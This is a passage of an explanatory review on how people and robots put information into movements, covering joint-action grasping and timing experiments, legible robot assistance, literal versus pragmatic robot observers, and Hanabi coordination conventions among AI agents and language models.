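These experiments isolate the effect of a clear leader better than the maze does, because the follower didn't adapt to the leader. But the follower was a program built on the assumption of optimal behaviour, and the leader's measure of clarity used the same assumption. A person who relies on different cues or has other targets in mind might gain less from the same movements.

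## Testing whether people send and read such signals in joint tasks

Only experiments with people can show how much people gain from clearer movements. Suppose two people each have to press one of two buttons, and they succeed only if they press the same one. A sound test of whether one signals to the other would have these features:

- Only one of them knows which button is right, so she has something to tell.
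- They can't speak or gesture, so the information has to pass through the task.
- The researchers also record her pressing the buttons alone, which shows how she moves when she has nobody to inform.
- They measure three things separately: how her movement changed, what her partner concluded from it, and how well the pair did.

These measures can give conflicting results. Her partner may miss an exaggerated movement, or read an ordinary one correctly. The pair may also succeed only because he waits until she has pressed her button.

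A change in how someone moves doesn't by itself show that they are communicating. For example, people slow down more at the end of a reach when they hand an object to someone than when they put it down alone. An onlooker could use that difference to tell which one they are doing, but people may slow down only to avoid bumping the other person's hand. Partners who have to finish together may also change their speed to match their timing, and they tend to copy each other's movements. Even fast, involuntary corrections of the arm can depend on what a partner needs.

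It also helps to keep the partner and the task the same and change only whether the partner needs the information. If the actor exaggerates her actions only when her partner needs it, care and timing are unlikely explanations.

### A theory of informative movement

*Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) sets out a formal theory of such signals. *Sensorimotor communication* means changing a useful movement so that it also informs someone. A volleyball player might exaggerate a pass to the right so that her teammate can tell where the ball is going. Unlike a nod or a pointing finger, which only communicates, the exaggerated pass also moves the ball.

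The theory assumes that partners try to make the whole task succeed, not just their own part of it. One partner may therefore accept a tiring or awkward movement if it helps the other enough. She finds an informative movement by taking the usual ways of reaching her goal and discarding those that would also be typical of a rival goal.

In a simple version with invented numbers, the player's hand early in a pass is on average 1 cm right of centre when she passes right and 1 cm left when she passes left, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in both cases. To signal a pass to the right, she starts with the usual positions for that pass and discards some of them. The more typical a position is of a pass to the left, the more likely she is to discard it. She always discards the average left-hand position and almost never discards one far away from it. The positions she keeps average 1.35 cm right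 of centre instead of 1 cm. If the two passes already averaged 2 cm either side of centre, the same rule would move her average only from 2 cm to 2.03 cm.

The exaggeration is therefore greatest where the usual movements overlap but have begun to separate. Pezzulo and colleagues found this in simulations of movements to two targets. The signalling path soon moved away from the usual one, then came back towards it near the end. A simulated observer recognised the target sooner from the signalling path than from the usual one.

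To decide how much to exaggerate, the signaller weighs how far her movements depart from the usual ones, which stands in for effort, against a penalty that grows if the observer's probability for the right goal is likely to stay too low. This resembles the test for costly signals, but neither quantity measures the energy she spends or how much a misunderstanding would harm the pair. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the costs and left out muscles and the mechanics of the body.

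They also fitted the theory to an experiment in which two people had to grasp the top or bottom of a bottle-like object at the same moment. Only the leader knew which end to grasp. Compared with a baseline in which nobody needed a signal, leaders raised their hands more when reaching for the top and lowered them more when reaching for the bottom. A model without signalling fitted these movements worst. Adding signalling made the fit close to perfect, and the best fit came from letting the amount of signalling change during the reach.

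This shows that leaders changed their movements as the theory describes. It is weaker evidence that they weighed effort against success, because the researchers fitted the amount of signalling to the data rather than predicting it. Leaders may have reduced their signalling because the follower seemed confident, or because they had to grasp the bottle accurately at the end.

The theory also predicts that how much a signaller exaggerates depends on which other target she thinks her partner is considering. Suppose there are targets on the left, in the centre and on the right, and she is reaching for the one on the left. In simulations, she had to exaggerate more and for longer to rule out the centre than the right. If her partner is hesitating between left and centre but she thinks he is hesitating between left and right, she will stop exaggerating too early.

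### Leaders who know where to grasp

Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, studied a similar grasping task with seven pairs of people. Partners sat facing each other, each with a bottle-shaped object 30 cm tall. Its upper part was narrow enough to grip between finger and thumb, while the lower part needed the whole hand. One partner heard a tone that indicated which part to grasp. The other heard only "same" or "opposite" and had to work out which part to grasp from the first partner's movement.

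The researchers never told participants that one of them was leading, and swapped the roles between blocks of trials. Partners couldn't talk, and they earned more money the more often they both followed their instructions and touched their objects at nearly the same moment. They followed the instructions in about 94% of trials. On average, they touched the objects 103 milliseconds apart when their actions matched and 112 milliseconds apart when their actions differed, which was not a significant difference.

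When people led, they raised their wrists higher on the way to the upper part and kept them lower on the way to the lower part than when they followed. They also closed their fingers more for the narrow part, and their wrists reached top speed earlier. All these differences were significant, and each could have given the follower more or earlier information.

Sacheli and colleagues compared leaders with followers but had no baseline of people grasping alone, unlike the data that Pezzulo and colleagues modelled. This matters because following also changes how people move. Followers took longer to start. When they had to grasp the lower part while the leader grasped the upper one, they raised their wrists more than when both grasped the lower part, apparently because they were copying the leader. Compared with these raised reaches, a leader's low reach can look more exaggerated than it was.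 Copying was also associated with poorer timing (r = −.29).

Leaders' grips on the narrow part were also less variable. Consistent movements help a partner time his own, but they don't necessarily reveal the leader's goal. Three experiments in *Communication and action predictability* (2022) support treating predictability and communication as different strategies. People did less to keep their actions predictable when they could communicate, and they combined the two strategies when communication was limited.

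The 2013 grasping study measured the signals and the joint result but didn't establish that clearer signals led to better results. Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) examined this link in *Interactional leader–follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions* by modelling how pairs changed over repeated rounds. They concluded that leaders' signals improved the pair's later performance and that leaders adjusted their signals based on earlier rounds. Followers' copying depended more on what the leader was doing at that moment.

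In an experiment by Vesper and Richardson (2014), pairs tapped a series of targets in time with each other, but only the leader knew which target came next. Leaders made larger movements than they needed to, and the size of the movement indicated to the follower how far away the next target was. A review by Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues (2026), *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning*, cites this experiment as evidence that leaders take account of what their partner can perceive, and that these larger movements make their actions easier to predict.

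### Movement times that carry a message

*Using Violations of Fitts' Law to Communicate during Joint Action* (Vesper, Schmitz and Knoblich, 2016) came closer to a complete test. In each of 12 pairs, the leader moved her finger to one of three targets in a row, and the follower then had to move to the matching target on his side of the table. The study included a solo baseline and varied whether the follower needed the leader's help.

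Under Fitts' law, the time a person needs to reach a target depends on log2(2 × distance ÷ width). The three targets were 20, 40 and 60 cm from the start, and 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 cm wide. The formula gives 4.64 for each, because the farther targets were proportionally larger. A leader who moved naturally should therefore take about the same time to reach any of them, so the follower could not use the time to work out which target the leader was moving to.

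A tone marked the start of each trial and another marked the leader's arrival at the target. In one block of 72 trials, the follower could see her hand. In another, he couldn't see it, but the pitch of the arrival tone differed for each target. In the third, he couldn't see her hand and the tones were all the same, so he could infer the target only from the time between them. The leader could lengthen that time by waiting before she moved or by moving more slowly.

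The researchers measured the clarity of a timing signal by dividing the average difference between neighbouring targets by the overall standard deviation. A value of 1 means that neighbouring targets differ by one standard deviation on average.

| What the follower could perceive | Clarity of the wait before moving | Clarity of the movement time | Follower chose the right target |
|---|---|---|---|
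| The leader's hand | 0.55 | 0.12 | 94% |
| A different pitch for each target | 0.47 | 0.28 | 80% |
| Only the time between two identical tones | 0.70 | 1.23 | 63% |

Leaders' movement times indicated the target much more clearly when timing was the followers' only cue (p < .001 compared with either of the other conditions). The differences in waiting were not significant. In the solo baseline, leaders moved at different average speeds to the three targets. In the timing-only condition, they moved to all three at roughly the same speed, so the farther targets took longer to reach.

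This is strong evidence that leaders changed the movement to communicate, because the same people did so with the same partner mainly when he needed the information. Surprisingly, they changed the movement itself even though he couldn't see it and they could have produced the same interval between the tones by waiting.

Followers did much better than the 33% expected from guessing. But the researchers had told leaders to help, and had told followers that their only information would come from the leader's action. The screen also showed after every trial whether the targets had matched. Pairs therefore had many chances to learn what a long or short interval meant, so the 63% doesn't show how well a stranger would understand the first interval.

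Leaders who gave clearer signals tended to have more successful partners (r = .52), but with 12 pairs the correlation was not significant (p = .08, rough 95% interval −0.08 to 0.84). One follower did no better than chance although his leader's timing was very clear. Vesper and colleagues say he never understood the signals.

### What observers make of a movement

A pair's success depends on both partners, so it can't show how well observers read movements in general. *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) tested observers on their own. Participants watched an animated box slide along a line at different speeds, with the end of its path hidden, and judged whether it was going to a near or a far location. In one version, the box slid straight there. In another, it slid to a point in the middle and then reappeared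 at its final location, so its speed could only hint at a later goal.

Observers noticed the differences in speed and systematically linked them to the two locations. They agreed less about what a speed meant when it referred to the later goal. Two further experiments suggested that this was because observers interpreted the speeds differently, not because they had trouble telling them apart.

Dockendorff and colleagues had expected observers to link fast movements with the far location, because people naturally move faster over longer distances. In the two-tone timing experiment, a slow movement could suggest a distant target, because a longer interval meant a longer distance. The same change in speed can therefore suggest opposite goals, depending on whether observers see the speed or only learn how long the movement took.

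### The effort of signalling

In the grasping and timing experiments, nobody knew how much an exaggerated movement cost the leader. In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) set this cost themselves. Two players jointly controlled a movement on a flat surface, each controlling one dimension. The sender knew where a hidden target was, and the receiver wanted to find it. The sender could reveal the location through her part of the movement, but at a cost.

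The game-theoretic model predicted both separating equilibria, in which senders signal, and pooling equilibria, in which they don't, and both occurred. As the model predicted, senders signalled less when signalling cost more and when the receiver was less uncertain. The test for costly signals is consistent with this. However, the two players did not have identical aims, so a sender might have kept quiet for reasons that wouldn't apply to partners with the same aims.

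Effort can also affect how partners treat each other later. In *Sensorimotor communication fosters trust and generosity*, McEllin and Michael (2022) had people play a game in which they pressed a button to choose one of two boxes while a partner dragged a marker to the same box. Both players earned more points for reaching the right box faster. The partners were programs, but the researchers used a simulated waiting room and slightly irregular movements to make participants think they were playing with other people.

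Some partners curved towards the correct box from the start, while others moved straight ahead and turned only near the end. A third kind made the same early curve when the participant already knew the answer. Participants believed this partner didn't know they had the answer, so the partner seemed to be making an effort to help even though the signal was useless. A separate check confirmed that people thought the early curves took more effort.

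In the first experiment, 72 participants then decided how many points to give each partner. Later experiments used a trust game, in which a player gives points to a partner and relies on the partner to return some. Across the experiments, people trusted partners more if the partners had put effort into signalling. They were more generous both to partners who had made an effort and to those whose signals had been useful.

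For partners who will work together again, a signal may therefore be worth slightly more than the steps it saves on the current task. McEllin and Michael measured this benefit with points in an online game straight after the task, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last or how it would compare with the effort of signalling all day.

### When people keep signalling, and when they teach

The 2026 review by Sacheli and colleagues qualifies the idea that people signal only as much as they need to. People usually signal less once a partner no longer needs the information, but some continue in order to maintain the system they have built. This can make sense if the partner has learned to rely on the signals. If a leader who has always slowed down for distant targets doesn't do so in one round, her partner may think the target is near.

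The review also distinguishes two ways of changing a movement. A person can make it more predictable, so that a partner can anticipate it, or more surprising, so that the partner pays attention and learns something. Adults do both when they show infants how to use an object. They repeat and simplify their actions, and they speed up or slow down depending on what they are teaching. Parents shake a rattle faster than usual, for example, but turn on a light switch more slowly. Infants pay more attention to such movements and copy the actions more often.

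This evidence is about teaching and doesn't show that adults use the same movements to coordinate with infants, which Sacheli and colleagues note nobody has studied directly. The closest evidence they describe is a 2009 experiment in which adults used the timing of their moves on a virtual board to tell a partner about a location. These adults emphasised the signal more when they thought their partner was a child, although the partner was always another adult. Because only their belief about the partner changed, the experiment is good evidence that people adapt their signals to the person they think is watching.

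### Robots that show what they are about to do

In 2015, Anca Dragan and colleagues had people work on a task with a robot whose motion was legible, predictable or *functional*, meaning it only had to reach the goal without hitting anything. Legible motion led to smoother collaboration than predictable motion, and functional motion could harm coordination and people's opinion of the robot. These results gave robot designers an early reason to test motion with people who work with the robot as well as people who only watch it.

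*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reverses the usual roles in legible motion. The person steers the robot with a joystick, while the robot infers her goal and helps in a way that shows what it has inferred. When two objects lie in almost the same direction, ordinary help towards either one looks much the same, so she may keep steering when the robot could finish alone.

The researchers first tested the clearer help on a screen with 20 people, each of whom steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects five times at each of three levels of clarity. The program stopped halfway, and participants reported whether the robot had understood and which object it had inferred. In a second experiment, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Each person did this five times with ordinary help and five times with clearer help, for 150 trials in all.

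| Measure | Screen, ordinary help | Screen, medium clarity | Screen, high clarity | Robot arm, ordinary help | Robot arm, clearer help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% | – | – |
| Trials in which they named the object it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% | – | – |
| Rating for intuitiveness (out of 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
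| Rating for collaboration (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Completion time | – | – | – | 9.9 seconds | 11.1 seconds |

On the screen, the medium setting gave almost all the benefit. The high setting didn't significantly improve understanding or reduce effort further, and some people found it too assertive. These results are a reason to stop adding clarity once the observer has understood.

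With the robot arm, movements took about 12% longer when the help was clearer, but average joystick input fell by 27%. If that average was taken over the whole movement, as it was in the on-screen task, total input fell by less, roughly 18%, because the trials were longer. The system is meant for people with motor impairments, who may accept an extra second for less steering, but a factory that runs the same movement thousands of times a day might not.

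The screen experiment measured what people thought the robot had inferred, but the robot-arm experiment didn't, because stopping the arm halfway could have been unsafe. People's ratings of intuitiveness and collaboration with the arm were very strongly correlated (r = .93), so they may reflect one general impression rather than two separate benefits.

The question about the inferred object has another problem. Participants knew which object they wanted, so whenever the robot had guessed correctly, they could give the right answer just by assuming it had. A harder test would measure how soon people noticed and corrected a robot that was confidently pursuing the wrong object. The researchers didn't test this directly. Clearer motion might expose the mistake sooner, but a robot that also takes more control when it is confident might be harder to overrule.

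### From the laboratory to ordinary work

Most of these experiments prevented partners from talking. They show that people can put information into a movement when they have no better way to send it, but not how often they would do so if they could just say "the left one". Movement has an advantage where speech is too slow or too hard to hear, as in a fast team sport or on a building site.

The experiments also made the signals unusually easy to notice. Followers sat opposite the leader or listened for a tone, with little else to attend to, and they chose between two or three goals. A nurse or a cook may be watching several people, each of whom could be doing many things. But laboratory partners were often strangers who worked together for an hour or less, which may have made the signals harder to read. Colleagues with years of practice may understand a much smaller change in movement, or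 have a convention that makes the change unnecessary.

In many everyday tasks, the first person's action determines what the second must do. *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions* (2026) gives the example of two people loading a bicycle onto a car rack. Once one person takes hold of one end, the other has to take the opposite end. An ordinary grasp can coordinate such a pair without any exaggeration. The researchers wanted the follower's choices to depend on the leader's actions in this way, so they used a continuous game in which one player made moves and the other undid them.

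Exaggeration can also cause failures that don't show up in a laboratory task with a wide margin for error. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that footballers who disguise a penalty kick sometimes miss the goal. A worker who swings a heavy load out to one side to show where it is going takes a risk that someone reaching for a plastic bottle doesn't.

Driving would suit a field test. A driver who moves to one side of her lane before turning may be informing the driver behind, or just lining up for the turn. Researchers could compare her position on an empty road with her position when someone is following, and check whether the following driver slows down sooner when she moves over early. Braking would be harder to interpret, because a driver who brakes earlier with a car close behind may just want to avoid being hit.

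## When signaller and observer misjudge each other

A driver who moves over early before a turn helps the driver behind only if he interprets the movement as she meant it. Both rely on assumptions about whether she is trying to inform him, which code they share and which goals he thinks she might have. If one of these assumptions is false, even a well-chosen signal can mislead him.

### Reading teaching into plain behaviour, or missing it

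Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study robots that are wrong about whether a person is teaching them. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is off limits, the person keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, someone who is just walking uses each surface half the time, while someone who is teaching always walks on the grass.

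In this invented example, the robot starts out 80% sure that the grass is fine. After seeing her on the pavement, a literal robot lowers this to 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6) and still guesses that the grass is fine. A pragmatic robot reasons that a teacher would have used the grass if she could, so it concludes that the grass is off limits. The table shows how often each robot guesses right.

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
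|---|---|---|
| Just walking | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does badly with the ordinary walker because it treats her choice of the pavement as a message. The literal robot misses the teacher's message whenever the grass is off limits.

Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a teaching human always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching. The proof covers any task in which both partners receive the same payoff:

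1. A pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to a teaching human, so putting a literal robot in its place can't improve the result.
2. The teaching human adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, so with that robot she does at least as well as a human who isn't teaching.
3. A literal robot responds as well as possible to a human who isn't teaching, so putting a pragmatic robot in its place can't improve the result.

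The literal assumption is therefore safer, because its worst result is better. It isn't always the better choice, because the robot can't control whether a person is teaching. In the example, the pragmatic robot guesses right more often overall if more than half the people it meets are teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile routes that Ho and colleagues had recorded. Each robot had to work out which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot when both learned from people who were teaching, but that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as its model assumed, so the problem was its model of people.

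Part of the problem was that the teaching model described only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the model of plain play did. When the researchers simulated a mixture of people who fit each model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

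A model that predicted people's moves better didn't make the pragmatic robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with the example of a robot that assumes two goals are equally common when one is twice as common as the other. Even if its model has the right frequency of every action for each goal, the robot will underestimate the chance that an ambiguous action was aimed at the more common goal. A worse model that overestimates how often the common goal leads to that action happens to cancel the error.

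An observer who reads too much into actions becomes suddenly confident after an ordinary one, usually because of something the person didn't do. An observer who fails to recognize teaching keeps hesitating even after the person has done something that should have made her goal clear. A cautious remedy is to start by reading actions literally and give more weight to teaching as evidence builds up that this person teaches. In the kitchen simulations, a robot that expected flawless solo cooking lost nothing with a teaching human. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about their teachers.

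### A code that the new partner doesn't know

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend one of eight shared tokens to point out all her partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game, and under the strict rules the score is then zero.

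If a player points out a green card, her partner learns its colour. If the two give colour hints only when a card is ready to play, he also learns that he should play it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the colour *grounded* information because it follows from the rules, while the instruction to play depends on a convention.

Programs often learn such games by *self-play*, in which the same learning program controls every player. Early in training, a hint may happen to come before a successful response. The reward makes both more likely to recur, even if a different hint would have worked equally well. Different coincidences in another training run can lead to a different code. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

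Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but strangers who choose among those match one time in nine and average 0.11. If both pull the tenth, they earn 0.9.

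*Other-play* trains an agent with a partner whose labels the program shuffles in ways that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so a code such as "red means discard" stops working. The designers have to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. Codes that don't depend on those labels can also survive, and one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". In a small test with 20 people from a board game club, the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and a self-play agent 9.15, counting points earned in games that ended early.

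*Off-belief learning* trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had produced them, while expecting everyone to play well from now on. At level 1 that policy is random, so the agent learns from a hint only what the rules guarantee. At level 2 the agent interprets past actions as level-1 play, and so on. Each later level adds a step of pragmatic interpretation, building on a starting point that separately trained agents share.

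A toy game from the 2021 paper shows how this caution can lower the score. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal with a light, which loses no points, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which loses 5. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Self-play agents use the light and gain or lose 10, depending on whether their codes match. A level-1 agent removes the wall and scores 5 with any partner who guesses what he sees. If p is the chance that Bob shares Alice's code, using the light scores 20p − 10 on average, which is better than removing the wall only when p is above 75%.

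The table gives average two-player Hanabi scores from the same paper. The self-play agents had a different network design, so the comparison with them is rough.

| Method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With a program that imitates human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
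| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 loses about three points when it plays with a copy of itself because it infers nothing from a partner's reasons for choosing a hint. Hu and colleagues also note that people often adapt to each other and form conventions during a game, which their method doesn't capture.

### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested methods with stand-ins for human players, trained on more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live. Off-belief learning still led, averaging 21.04 points with the stand-ins, compared with 13.91 for other-play and 5.43 for the language model DeepSeek-R1. Giving DeepSeek-R1 a description of the site's conventions raised its score to 9.91. The stand-ins themselves averaged 22.76. No live people took part, and DeepSeek-R1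 played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that a strong enough reward for varied play leads separate runs of an idealised learning method to the same policy, and reports a new best Hanabi score for teams of separately trained agents. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that estimates what kind of partner it has and adapts during play. The agent worked with unfamiliar human partners in a version of the cooking game Overcooked.

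Language models' knowledge of words doesn't reliably give them a shared code. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models the game with the cat and the dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took "dog" to be the natural reading. When GPT-5.2 was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, although it was no more consistent about which code was natural.

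Stronger models did not reliably do better. Two small models nearly always removed the wall, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it made some smaller models do so less often.

The researchers then added a short principle to the prompts, telling agents to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. The agents now consistently removed the wall. Failures became less common in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in tasks where partners could have built a convention as they played, the agents kept choosing the safe option.

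*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder effect. In full games of Hanabi, teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini had scores between those each model achieved with copies of itself. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models, and an average over a long game can hide the moments when a code fails.

### A goal that is missing from the list

An observer using Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on their list, so the result shows which listed goal fits best, even if none fits well. When the true goal isn't listed, a clear signal can make the observer confident in the wrong one.

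Suppose a robot watches a cook who wants a tomato salad, but it knows only about the sandwich and the soup. It gives each dish a prior of 50%. It expects that 90% of the time she will choose evenly among the ingredients her dish still needs, and that otherwise she will pick one of the three ingredients at random. A second robot expects the same for the two dishes, but it gives each a prior of 45% and gives the remaining 10% to "something else", under which every ingredient is equally likely.

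| Tomatoes added so far | Soup, if only two dishes are listed | Soup, if "something else" is listed | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 76% | 17% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 31% | 69% |

The soup needs only two tomatoes, so the third fits neither dish. The robot with two dishes on its list still gives the soup a 99% probability, because a third tomato is just as unlikely if the cook is making a sandwich. She can't correct the robot by adding her tomatoes more clearly. A pragmatic robot could be misled further, since it might take the first tomato as a deliberate request for soup.

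One sign that the true goal is missing from the observer's list is that he stays confident while the signaller keeps doing things he didn't expect, or undoes his help. He can reserve some probability for an unlisted goal. He can also check how probable her actions were under the goal he thinks most likely, and ask her if that probability is very low. Neither method helps while the true goal and a listed one call for the same actions, as with the first two tomatoes. A higher prior for "something else" would help the robot detect the salad sooner, but would also make it hesitate more often when the goal really is a soup. Milli and Dragan's experiment doesn't test this problem, because the true combination of colours was always among the robot's eight candidates.

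### A habit that looks like a message

An observer who expects everyone to move efficiently may mistake a limp, a clumsy reach or a habitual detour for a signal. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020) propose in *Beyond rationality* that people avoid this by judging each person against how that person usually moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned someone's peculiar movements and discounted them when working out her goal. In the second, participants described what they saw in their own words. Whether they attributed extra movement to a goal depended on how efficient it was for that person, not on how far the path departed from the most efficient one.

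Suppose a worker carrying a box swings wide to the right. Her partner thinks she tries to signal on 20% of trips and swings wide on half of those. If she swings wide on only 5% of the trips when she isn't signalling, as people normally do, the chance that she is signalling this time rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.04), or 71%. If she swings wide on half of those trips too, the movement is no evidence of a signal, and the chance stays at 20%.

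A partner who mistakes a person's habits for signals finds the same "message" in her movements whatever she is doing. He can learn how she usually moves by watching her do tasks whose goal is already obvious. If she is signalling to someone else while he watches, he may later dismiss a real signal as a habit. Her usual way of moving can also change with her mood. A single slip is harder to recognise than a habit, but it is less likely than a deliberate signal to recur when she has the same goal again.

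### Several observers at once

A signal that suits one observer may mislead another who has different alternatives in mind. On the fruit grid, the target is below and to the right of the start. Suppose one observer thinks the player wants either the target or a fruit straight below, while another thinks she wants either the target or a fruit straight to the right.

| First move | Posterior for the target, observer who considers the lower fruit | Posterior for the target, observer who considers the right-hand fruit |
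|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1/3 |
| Down | 1/3 | 1 |

One move in each direction makes both observers certain. If only one observer has to act right after the first move, the signaller should inform him first. If both have to, she should start with the move that prevents the more serious mistake. When no order of moves informs everyone in time, she may have to put extra effort into a clearer signal or let one observer tell the other what he has learned.

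Observers can also differ in what they see. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested this with one learner at a time, in a game about collecting valuable objects. The learner saw shapes and colours that stood for the objects' values. Some teachers saw both the values and the learner's view, and others saw only the values. The table gives average final scores for 164 pairs and for people who played without a teacher.

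| Teaching method | Teacher saw the learner's view | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |
| No teacher | – | 59 |

Teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours wrote messages about things like which corner was best, and these didn't help with the next layout. Most demonstrators played as well as they could, and each learner could relate their choices to what was on his own screen. This makes demonstration promising for a mixed audience, although the study didn't test one. Demonstrations were less precise, however, because a learner who sees a teacher collect a pink circle can't tell whether the colour, the shape or both made it valuable.

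The same problem arises when an experienced helper knows the cook's code and a new one doesn't. Both can infer that she wants soup if she starts with tomatoes, but only the experienced helper can infer it from which bag she chooses. An average score can hide this difference, so anyone testing the signal should record each observer's answer separately.

### A diagnostic procedure

Four tests help to separate these failures:

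1. **Swap the partner.** Bring in someone equally skilled who hasn't worked with the signaller. If the score falls sharply, the old pair probably relied on a private code.
2. **Remove the observer.** Record the signaller doing the same task alone. Movements that remain are habits or part of the task. Then show the recordings to the observer, mixed with some that she made for him. If he finds as many messages in the solo ones, he is over-reading.
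3. **Add an unlisted goal.** Give the signaller a goal the observer hasn't considered, and note how many unexpected actions he sees before he doubts his list.
4. **Compare inference with joint performance.** Stop some runs partway to ask the observer what the goal is, and let others finish. If he is right but the pair does badly, the signal may cost too much or come too late. In the pursuit task on the middle-sized grid, the follower identified the prey sooner without the team catching them any faster. If he is wrong but the pair does well, the task may not depend on the signal.

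The swap alone can't show which convention failed. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (*The Convention Gap*, 2026) offer a more detailed measure for Hanabi. They calculate how often a player's cards should fail if he uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards he can see, then subtract how often they do fail. In their example, eight unseen cards fit the hints and three are playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8.

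Averaged over many plays, the literal chance of failure exceeded the actual failure rate by 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people and by 16.4 for people playing with AI partners. The literal chance of failure was similar with all three AI partners, at 38% to 41%, but people's actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% to 34.4%. It was highest with the one agent that didn't choose its hints by reasoning about intentions. A partner who simply tends to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the pair has a convention.

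*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. People had their clearest advantage over off-belief learning agents when a hint about one card was a message about another. Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents' plays in situations where the agents seemed to rely on conventions. Blocking one situation lowered the score only slightly, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, compared with 0.77 for the separate losses added up. A tester who disables one signal at a time may therefore underestimate how much a pair depends on its conventions.
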